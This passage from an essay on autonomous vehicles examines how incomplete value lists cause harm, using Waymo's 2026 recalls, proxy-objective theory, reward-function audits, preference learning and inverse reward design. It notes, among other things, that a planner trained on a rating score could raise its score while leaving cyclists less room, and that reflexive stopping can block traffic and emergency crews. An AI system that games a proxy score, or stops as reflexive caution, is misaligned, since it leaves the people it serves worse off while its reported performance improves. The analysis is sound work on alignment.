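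This division of work is reasonable, because the principles exist to help a minister decide whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally, and that doesn't require knowing everything passengers want. But a developer would be wrong to treat the ten principles as a full account of how the public wants cars to behave. A car that parked safely on an empty industrial estate at night and left its passenger there could satisfy all ten. None of them mentions delay, although the first brings in the Highway Code, which has a rule against holding up a long queue of traffic.

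The department doesn't claim that the list is complete. It asks which behaviours are missing and whether any excluded areas should go back in. Respondents should be able to answer with values they can already name, but they are less likely to mention one that will occur to people only after they have seen a driverless car do something odd.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's cars have done several odd things on American roads in 2026, and the company's recalls describe them in unusual detail. These cases help show how often the problem is actually a missing value.

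Police on California freeways sometimes hold back traffic with a manoeuvre called a traffic break, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. There is no sign or posted limit. Hogan was baffled the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, as most drivers would.

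*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake while a patrol car was weaving to hold traffic back, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A plausible explanation is that the software had no rule connecting a weaving patrol car with an order to stay back. It is very unlikely that Waymo had forgotten to value obeying the police.

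A day earlier, three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The two incidents led California to ban Waymo from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides there (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

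On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is still working on a permanent fix and reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software by 6 November.

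The rule "obey the officer" doesn't cover what a car should do when the officer disappears from view. The car may sit at a junction the officer has left if it follows the last signal for too long, or drive into traffic the officer has just waved through if it goes back to obeying the traffic lights too soon. The eighth British principle, which covers instructions from emergency services, would apply here but doesn't settle which the car should follow. Hogan lists similar questions, including what the car should do when the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

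### Not detected, or not given enough weight

Before blaming a car's values for a mistake, people need to rule out a failure to detect what was in front of it. Suppose the software had received a perfect description of the scene. If it would then have driven properly, the fault was in perception. If it would still have made the same mistake, the fault was in how the planner used the information, including its weights and rules. Engineers can run a version of this test by replaying a recorded incident in a simulator with the closed lane correctly labelled.

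Waymo's official filings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), allow a rough sorting:

| Incidents | What the software detected | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 2026: cars drove past ramp-closure signs in six events | Not the closure | Perception |
| San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026: seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Unclear | Priorities, perception or both |
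| Flooded roads, recall of May 2026 | A lane that might be impassable | Slowed but didn't stop |
| School buses, recall of December 2025 | The bus, at least at first | Set off again too early |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for an earlier recall over construction zones. The stated defect is that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the zone, or both. Avoiding other hazards and staying out of construction zones are both good goals. If a car recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, it had both goals on its list and ranked them wrongly.

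Waymo's June software update addressed both possibilities. It made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June, but eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and the incident involving three cars near Burlingame happened three days later. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official description of these later incidents as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again doesn't identify the cause.

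The flooding case looks more like a fault in the planner. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The software either gave too little weight to the danger or underestimated the water's depth, and these faults need different repairs.

Two listed goals may have conflicted in the school bus cases. Waymo's cars stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions, in its description of the defect, features Waymo designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles. If those features made the cars set off early, a rule about getting out of the way overrode a rule about waiting for children. Waymo's update doesn't seem to have fixed the problem.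 In November NHTSA began looking into whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

These recalls are much better evidence of wrong priorities, and of rules that don't cover the situation, than of missing values. None is a clear case of a missing value, because it was clear without a survey that people want cars to stay out of construction zones, stop at floods and wait for school buses. The recalls also show that even a well-known value can take several attempts to put into software.

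Wilkins mentions an episode that better illustrates a missing value, in which Waymos swarmed an Atlanta suburb. Each car could have been driving legally, gently and at a safe distance. A planner that scores only its own car's next few seconds would not penalize the crowding, because its formula has no term for how many identical cars are already on the street. Human drivers rarely need to consider this because they don't usually travel in fleets.

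### What happens when a machine pursues an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proved that under certain conditions, leaving values off a list can do harm far out of proportion to the number left out. A car with nine tenths of people's values could therefore do much less than nine tenths as well as a car with all of them.

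Their model describes the world as a list of L attributes, each measured so that more is better:

s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L)

In the model, a person's true value, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

The machine works from a proxy objective, a goal that stands in for what the person really wants. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as resources allow.

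It follows that every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the machine has finished maximizing the proxy, and some unlisted attribute is still above its minimum. Then the machine could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve a listed one. That would raise the proxy, so the machine could not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then found that true value falls without limit, whichever attributes the designer leaves out, if and only if reducing any single attribute to its minimum is disastrous no matter how much of the others people get in exchange.

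An example with small numbers shows both results. Suppose an operator has nine units of effort to divide among quick trips, smooth rides and cyclists' peace of mind. True value is the sum of the three square roots, so the first unit spent on anything does more good than the fifth. The designer listed only quick trips and smooth rides. The operator starts with an even split of 3, 3 and 3, and the software then shifts effort towards the listed goods:

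| Quick trips, smooth rides, cyclists | Listed score | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 | 3.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 4.45, 4.45, 0.1 | 4.22 | 4.54 | 0.68 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | no lower limit |

The listed score rises by 22% while true value, measured with square roots, falls by 18%. A designer who watched only the listed score would see steady improvement throughout the decline.

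In the last column, true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. (The listed score would be the sum of two logarithms, and it would push the software in the same direction.) True value falls without limit as the cyclists' share approaches zero, because the logarithm of that share does. Logarithms therefore describe something people can't do without, while square roots describe something they would miss but could live without.

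Which of these models fits driving better depends on which value is missing. A cyclist's unease at being followed by a car is unpleasant but bounded, so the square-root model seems about right. But if a planner had no term for the safety of construction workers on foot in a closed lane, quicker trips would not compensate for the harm that might come to them.

Roads also differ from the model in ways that usually limit the damage. The theorem assumes that the machine can take resources from an unlisted attribute and give them to a listed one, but sometimes the same change improves both. Driving more slowly past a school reduces both injuries and noise, so a planner that counts only injuries will also make the street quieter. Hard limits can protect unlisted values too. A car that must leave cyclists two metres of space can't trade away all of their peace of mind, even if nobody listed it.

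### The argument and where it could fail

Put together, the case against treating any list as complete goes like this:

1. Designers compile their lists from what people say when asked, what experts think of, and what past incidents have exposed.
2. People care about some things that won't occur to them until a situation brings them to mind.
3. So designers can't know that a list is complete.
4. Some unlisted things compete with listed ones for the same time, road space or money.
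5. A planner that scores only the listed things will give up any amount of an unlisted one for a small gain on the list.
6. So a planner's score can keep rising while people become worse off, and the score alone won't reveal it.

The first three steps don't prove that every list has something missing, since a designer might happen to include everything. If people in many cities stopped suggesting anything new, that would be decent evidence that the list covered ordinary driving in those cities, but weaker evidence that it covered driving in a city where nobody had been asked.

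Gros and colleagues' reply to their own participants is a good objection to the second step. The things people find missing from the list may only be forms of harm it already includes, and often they are. Their category of psychological harm starts with momentary fear or nervousness, so it would cover the cyclist with a car close behind. Weather affects how likely an injury is, so it needs no weight of its own.

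But the reply doesn't cover damage to the car, which participants raised, or delay. Neither is a form of injury, distress or environmental harm, though a passenger who spends 20 minutes behind a bicycle has still lost time.

Researchers can check whether a suggested value is already covered by the list by describing two outcomes that are identical on every listed attribute and asking whether people still care which one happens. For example, two fleets in different cities might cause the same injuries, to people of the same ages who are equally blameless, with the same distress and environmental damage. In the first city the injuries are spread evenly, while in the second nearly all of them happen in the poorest district. Anyone who objects more to the second fleet cares about how harm is distributed, which adding up the harm more carefully won't capture.

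A broad category such as "distress" can include a concern that the car's software still leaves out. Software can't observe distress directly, so an engineer has to pick something measurable, such as the distance between the car and the bicycle when the car passes. This again leaves out the unease of being followed, because a car that is following isn't passing anyone.

Another objection is that nobody needs a list if the standard is broad enough. A driver who met Britain's "careful and competent" standard would have stayed behind the patrol car without having read a rule about traffic breaks, as Hogan did. Such a standard has no gaps of the ordinary kind, because we can always ask afterwards whether a careful and competent driver would have done the same.

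That makes it a good test for an inspector or a court, but a car's planning software has to act before anyone gives a verdict. Somebody must translate the phrase into goals that software can pursue and examiners can check, and when the Department for Transport tried, it produced a list of ten principles. People can use the phrase with each other because they share a great deal of background about what matters on a road. Software that learns from enough human driving may pick up much of that background, and this possibility is the strongest support for the objection. Developers would still need to test whether it had, and their set of tests would be another list.

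The "careful and competent" standard is also based on human drivers, who never face some of the questions that AVs raise. AVs can travel with nobody inside, and thousands of them can make the same mistake on the same night. The department added principles specific to AVs, which suggests that it doesn't think the human standard covers everything either.

The objection that most limits the argument is that leaving something out may do little harm if it is minor or if the machine doesn't optimize too hard. The example with square roots supports this. Taking the first unit away from cyclists lowered true value by only 0.04, while taking the last one lowered it by 0.76. If cyclists' peace of mind counted only a tenth as much as each of the other goods, leaving it off the list would lose about a quarter of one per cent of the value the operator could achieve. Even with logarithms, the loss from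 something that minor would build up very slowly.

But small omissions can add up. If the designer had left out a hundred things, each counting a tenth as much as a quick trip, the total loss would be 18%, the same as from leaving out one thing that counted as much as a quick trip. There are plausibly many of these small things on a road, such as splashing pedestrians, shining headlights into bedrooms or blocking the view of a shop.

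The optimisation may also be stronger than it seems. Although a planner that chooses among a few manoeuvres for the next few seconds isn't a very powerful optimiser, engineers adjust the software with each release and keep the versions that score better, which pushes its behaviour in the same direction for years. If each release cut the gap to cyclists by two centimetres, no single release would look reckless, but after 25 releases the gap would be half a metre smaller.

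Stopping early would avoid most of the damage, if designers knew when to stop. Suppose the operator begins with one unit spent on each good and six to spare. The software puts the spare units into quick trips and smooth rides, and true value, again measured with square roots, rises from 3 to 5. Once the spare units run out, the software starts taking from cyclists, and true value falls to 4.24. The best time to stop was when the listed score reached 4, but the score keeps rising after that, so a rising score doesn't show designers when to stop.

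## Designing with an unfinished list

Designers can't tell from the score alone that something is missing, so they need other ways to find and limit the damage. They can check the formula before a car uses it, learn it from people instead of writing it themselves, make the car treat it as uncertain, or revise it once cars are on the road. Each approach addresses a different gap, but none makes the list complete.

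### Checking the formula first

Many researchers train driving software by reinforcement learning. The software tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually adjusts to score higher. The formula that assigns the points is the reward function, which is a cost function with the signs reversed.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how many crashes published reward functions would allow. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely, and tried to compare how each of the ten reward functions scored three drives: reaching the destination, crashing halfway, and staying parked. Almost anyone would rank the crash last. They could make the comparison for nine of the functions, and in seven of those the crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven awarded a point for every metre travelled towards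 the destination. They estimated that under this function, crashing halfway along a one-kilometre trip earned 501 points, while staying parked earned none.

The other two formulas put the drives in the right order, so the researchers calculated how much crash risk each would accept. Suppose a car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, driving and staying parked score the same on average:

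parked score = p × success score + (1 − p) × crash score

One of these formulas was for crossing a junction with a poor view. It takes off 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit:

| Drive | Calculation | Score |
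|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 − (20 × 0.01) | 0.8 |
| Parked | −(100 × 0.01) | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − (10 × 0.01) | −10.1 |

The solution is p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this formula driving scores higher than staying parked even for a car that crashes about every 110 metres.

A penalty of 10 for a crash and a reward of 1 for success look reasonably strict on the page, which is why the calculation is worth doing. Rearranging the equation gives

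successes per crash = (parked score − crash score) ÷ (success score − parked score)

To require 100,000 kilometres (five million crossings) between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 points to about nine million.

Under the most cautious formula, a crash about every kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (The paper's printed score for the crash leaves out the car's speed, but the figure of about one crash per kilometre is right.)

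These formulas were written for research on simulated cars, one of them in a racing game, and no company has to use them on a road. There was also a practical reason to penalize crashes lightly. If the penalty is too large, a car that has just begun training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it during training until it reaches its true value.

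This calculation is more useful for finding bad weights than for finding missing values. Another of the paper's eight checks is to look for missing attributes, but a designer has to think of an attribute, such as passenger comfort, before noticing that the formula omits it. The paper lists candidates to help, though that list could also be incomplete.

Checking a formula carefully can also show that it measures a listed value badly. If a formula awards points for the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels. They also judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving instead of a result. One formula penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

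All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably in the simulator. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design of these functions still received too little attention, and added that the same problems affect cost functions in conventional planners.

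### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to give a drive a numerical score, but they can often say which of two drives they prefer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that uses these comparisons. The software shows a person two trajectories, which are paths with speeds, and uses the answer to narrow down how much weight the person gives to each feature of a drive. It then picks the next pair to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it can.

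Suppose an extra metre of room for a cyclist is worth somewhere between 0 and 10 minutes to a commuter. The software first asks about a trade at 5 minutes, then at 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to about 20 seconds. People make mistakes, so the software treats some values as less probable after each answer instead of ruling them out. Researchers commonly calculate those probabilities with the logit formula for two options.

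The method resembles a choice experiment that adapts its questions to earlier answers. In its usual form, it is also limited to weighing features that the designers wrote down. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features, such as speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane, and none concerned cyclists or pedestrians.

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could find a feature that the designers had missed. They wrote four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories on a simulated road with one other car, and a small neural network learned a fifth feature from each driver's answers. On 75 further pairs, the fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of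 the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%.

The original four features produced almost the same ideal trajectory for nearly everyone, but the trajectories differed once the fifth was added. The drivers had looked more alike than they were because the original list couldn't express their differences. A company that finds its customers all want the same driving style should check whether its questionnaire also leaves out a feature on which they differ.

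But the network could only build its feature from the data it received. For one driver, it gave a high value to being just to the left of the other car but treated being ahead and being behind as equally good, because its data included the distance between the cars but not which was in front. When Katz and colleagues added data on whether the gap was growing, they found that this driver preferred to be ahead. The network also could not have learned anything about a cyclist's unease, because there were no cyclists on the simulated road. This kind of learning can pick up a value that nobody has named if the scenes give drivers a reason to show it and the data record it.

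### Copying human drivers

Imitating drivers can capture more preferences than a survey, because drivers respond to many things they would never mention in one. A planner trained on good drivers might learn to move 20 centimetres away from oncoming lorries even if nobody asked for it.

A car that learns from recordings of human drivers may learn their bad habits as easily as their good ones. A recording of a driver passing a cyclist closely shows what the driver did, but not whether the driver was in a hurry, distracted or avoiding a pothole. And where drivers and cyclists disagree about how much room is enough, the recordings reflect the drivers' view. Developers can leave out the worst examples, but they need another list of criteria to choose them.

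Imitation also offers little help in situations the recorded drivers never met. Bıyık (2021) describes an autonomous car that meets an unusually aggressive driver and has an accident because it matches the driving it was shown. The recordings contained what people did around ordinary traffic but didn't separately record their goals, which the car would need to know once the usual manoeuvre stopped working. They also don't show how a considerate person would drive an empty car, or one of fifty identical cars on the same street.

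### Rating possible paths

Waymo has collected human judgements about unusual situations directly. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), software and then human reviewers searched the company's driving logs for scenes such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, only about 0.03% qualified. The published collection has 4,021 clips. For some of them, trained raters chose three possible paths for the car's next five seconds and scored each out of 10.

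Raters start each path at 10 points and take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may take off more when a path has several faults. Read literally, these rules give a path whose only fault is a near-miss a score of 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient. Yet Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a path that is safe and feasible. A crash would often also involve a late reaction, a broken law or both, which would lower the score to 6 or 4, but a near-miss might involve neither.

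The raters could also look ahead in the recording to see what other road users did next, which a car can't do. If a car slows down for a child who then stays on the pavement, a rater who has looked ahead may mark the braking as unnecessary.

Other researchers can test their planners against the ratings. A planner that follows a rated path closely gets that path's score, and one that strays gets less, though never below 4. At about 40 km/h and above, the planner's path can be up to a metre to either side of the rated path after three seconds and still get the rated path's full score. So if raters gave 10 points to a path that leaves a cyclist two metres of room, a planner that leaves only one metre could also get 10.

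This matters more once developers train on the score. Of the planners that Xu and colleagues describe, the highest-scoring one received the rating score as its reward during training. That made the score a proxy objective with its own gaps, so a planner could raise its score while leaving cyclists less room.

It is also unclear whose judgement the score represents. Xu and colleagues call the raters experts but don't report how many there were or who they were. People who commute by bicycle might score the same paths differently from people who drive. Waymo could test this by having groups of cyclists, wheelchair users and bus drivers rate the same clips, and it could publish each group's scores separately. It could also let raters take off points for reasons that aren't on the form and describe those reasons in their own words. If many raters gave the same new reason, the company would have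 found a value missing from the form.

### Asking a language model

Some of the planners in Waymo's test are built on large language models that can also process images, so any moral leanings in those models could affect how a car drives. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Korean university KAIST, tested five models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. In each dilemma, an AV with failed brakes had to endanger either its passengers or some pedestrians. The researchers varied each group's size, its risk of death and its shares of young people and women, as well as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The combinations produced 13,122 dilemmas.

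The models differed significantly in whom they chose to save, so a developer who picks a model is also choosing among those preferences. The expected number of deaths, age and gender all affected GPT-4's choices. Germany's rules forbid a car to use age or gender, and nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected gender as a factor when the survey gave them that option.

All of these models are old, and newer ones may answer differently. The researchers revised their instructions to the models until the answers became stable, which makes the results easier to analyse but hides how much the wording might affect the answers. A developer would have to repeat such tests with every new model.

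Even a perfectly consistent language model would be a poor substitute for asking the public. It learns from an enormous amount of writing, but nobody chose the writers to represent the people who share a road with the car. It would be safer to have a model suggest values that might be missing from a list, then ask people whether they care about them.

### Treating the formula as a clue

Designers usually test a robot's formula in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the robot treat the formula as evidence of what its designer wanted, and as good evidence only for situations like those tested.

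Their example is a robot that crosses a grid of squares to reach a target. The designer writes a formula that rewards the robot for getting there quickly and for choosing dirt paths over grass. The formula works when tested on maps with dirt and grass. Then the robot encounters lava, which the designer forgot to include. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight through, because the formula has no penalty for lava.

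Inverse reward design works backwards from the formula to the aims that might lie behind it. It starts from an assumption about designers:

probability of writing a formula ∝ exp(β × how well the resulting behaviour in the tests serves the true aims)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is higher for more skilful designers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then converts this into the probability of each possible set of aims. No test map had lava, so a designer who hated lava and one who didn't care about it could have written the same formula. The robot therefore has to allow for both possibilities.

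An AV also needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Suppose its designers tested it only on dry roads, and it now reaches a sheet of water. Driving round the water takes four minutes and loses 1 point a minute. The software assigns equal probability to the designers having scored driving through water at −20, 0 or +20 points. The average is 0, which is better than the detour's −4, so a car that goes by the average drives in. A car that plans for the worst possibility scores driving through at −20 and goes round.

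Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of worst-case planning. In their simulations the robot mostly avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor data. It did worse when another program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and the formula scored those labels. The robot then had more difficulty inferring the designer's aims, because the behaviour it used as evidence depended on the labels instead of directly on the sensor data. Labels can also hide a danger. If an AV's vision software labels a flooded lane as wet tarmac, a planner that receives only the label will detect nothing unfamiliar.

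The method is a direct response to missing values, and it is the only one here that can protect something before anybody has thought of it. But it has several limits:

- The robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. A car might refuse to cross a harmless carpet of leaves.
- The true aims have to be among those the software considers, at least approximately. If it has no way to represent how crowded a street is with identical cars, it can't be uncertain about whether crowding matters.
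- The calculation requires the software to work out what the robot would do under many different formulas, which is slow even on a small grid.

Asking the designer is one way to reduce the first problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes software that asks designers to choose between formulas, selecting the questions that would reveal most about their true aims. This worked substantially better in new environments than the original method. It suits a designer working at a desk, but not a car that has just reached the water and needs an answer in seconds.

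### When stopping is the wrong kind of caution

A cautious planner also needs a baseline to compare its options with. If every option might be terrible, "avoid the worst" can't settle the choice until the designer decides what counts as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines. When they fixed the value of the robot's starting position at zero, the robot tended to stay there if it was very uncertain. When they used the robot's typical behaviour in the tests, it tried to carry on in the way that had worked before. This second baseline gave the best results in their simulations.

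Unlike staying put on a grid, which harms nobody, stopping on a road creates an obstacle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion.

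Each request was sensible by itself, but problems arose because the same uncertainty affected the whole fleet at once. Suppose a company has 50 people answering requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can handle 100 cars a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one blocks its junction for ten minutes.

Stopping can also delay emergency crews. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 reports of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. A car that stops because it doesn't recognise a fire scene may feel safe to its passenger while it blocks a fire engine.

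A rule that the car should always get out of the way is no better. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

So designers can't choose one "safe" action for every case of doubt. They need to estimate the harm from stopping, pulling over, continuing slowly and turning back, which depends on facts such as whether anyone is under the car or a siren is approaching. Comparing these harms again requires weights, and the car has to apply them when its interpretation of the scene is least reliable. Designers can at least prepare for uncertain situations that will affect many cars at once. They can rehearse a power cut, and limit how many cars enter an area when the people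 answering the cars' requests are falling behind.

### Revising the list on the road

Gros and colleagues propose a "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop", in which developers keep updating an AV's goal function as people respond to how it behaves. Their experiment with Dutch students provides a first set of weights but doesn't test the loop, so it can't show whether the updates would improve anything or who would have the final say on them.

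*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) describes a British project on how the public could contribute. Researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people and ran two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Participants gave most priority to safety, legality and trust, and least to cost. The researchers also drew up several "ethical red lines" with broad support: self-driving vehicles should make the roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, and protect all road users equally. Sharing data with insurers or the police was acceptable if the company was open about it and respected privacy.

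Like "safety first", the ban on taking risks to save time would have to be restated as a limit on risk before a planner could use it. The two methods also produced different answers about the law. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicle must always obey road rules, but when the survey described a choice between breaking a rule and causing an injury, respondents wanted the vehicle to break the rule. The two groups may not disagree, since people stating a general principle often don't have the exceptions in mind. Questions about preferences should therefore describe the conflict explicitly.

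Reed and colleagues suggest showing people simulated AVs in staged scenes and asking which behaviour is acceptable. Repeating this with each major software release could provide numbers for a planner, such as the smallest gap that most cyclists accept. The results would still cover only the scenes somebody thought to stage.

Complaints and incident reports don't have that limit, because they come from what happens on the road. The San Francisco fire crews were reporting a kind of harm that hardly appears in crash statistics, since there was no collision. A useful reporting system needs space for people to describe what happened in their own words. A form that offers only "collision", "near-miss" and "traffic violation" has no category for a resident whose street fills with empty cars at five in the morning.

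Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. People complain more if they know which company owns the car, speak the local language and expect somebody to listen. A cyclist who changes route instead of complaining isn't counted. Designers should therefore use complaints to find possible additions to the list, then survey the people affected to learn how many care and how much.

Regulators can make companies act on the problems they find. Britain's 2024 Act lets the government fine an AV's developer, order it to correct a problem, and suspend or withdraw permission for the vehicle to drive itself. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more, without assigning blame. From July 2026, a 2024 California law lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These powers work best on faults that break a rule or cause visible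 harm. Regulators will find it harder to act on a cyclist's unease until the standard covers it.

### The people harmed first

The strongest moral objection to learning on the road is that somebody has to be hurt, or at least endangered, before the designers learn anything, and that person may never have agreed to share the road with the car. If a planner handles wheelchair users badly because nobody consulted them, they will be the ones hurt or endangered, while most of the benefit from what the designers learn will go to people who come later.

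The harm from a missing value depends on the size of the fleet. To use invented numbers, suppose a missing value leads to a serious injury once in every 10 million rides, and engineers notice the pattern after three injuries and take six weeks to correct it.

| Rides per week | Time until third injury | Expected injuries during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million | 60 weeks | 0.3 | 3.3 |
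| 5 million | 6 weeks | 3 | 6 |

With the larger fleet, the company finds the fault ten times as fast, but the cars injure nearly twice as many people. The difference comes entirely from the six weeks when the cars keep driving after the company knows about the fault. If the company stopped the affected rides during the repair, as Waymo did when it paused freeway trips, the total would fall to three injuries for either fleet.

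Defenders of AVs can reply that human drivers also learn from mistakes that hurt other people, and that each new driver must learn the same lessons again, whereas a software update reaches every car. Keeping AVs off the road until the list is complete would also hurt people if the cars are safer overall. These are good reasons to let AVs drive, but they don't excuse a company when someone is injured by a problem that a few conversations would have revealed.

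Companies can reduce the number of people harmed by gaps in the list. They can consult the groups most at risk before entering a new city, start with a small fleet, and investigate near-misses as seriously as crashes, since they can learn the same things from a near-miss without anyone being injured. For the injuries that still happen, they could pay compensation promptly without making the victim prove that the software was at fault. Fault would be especially hard to prove here because the car may have followed its formula exactly.
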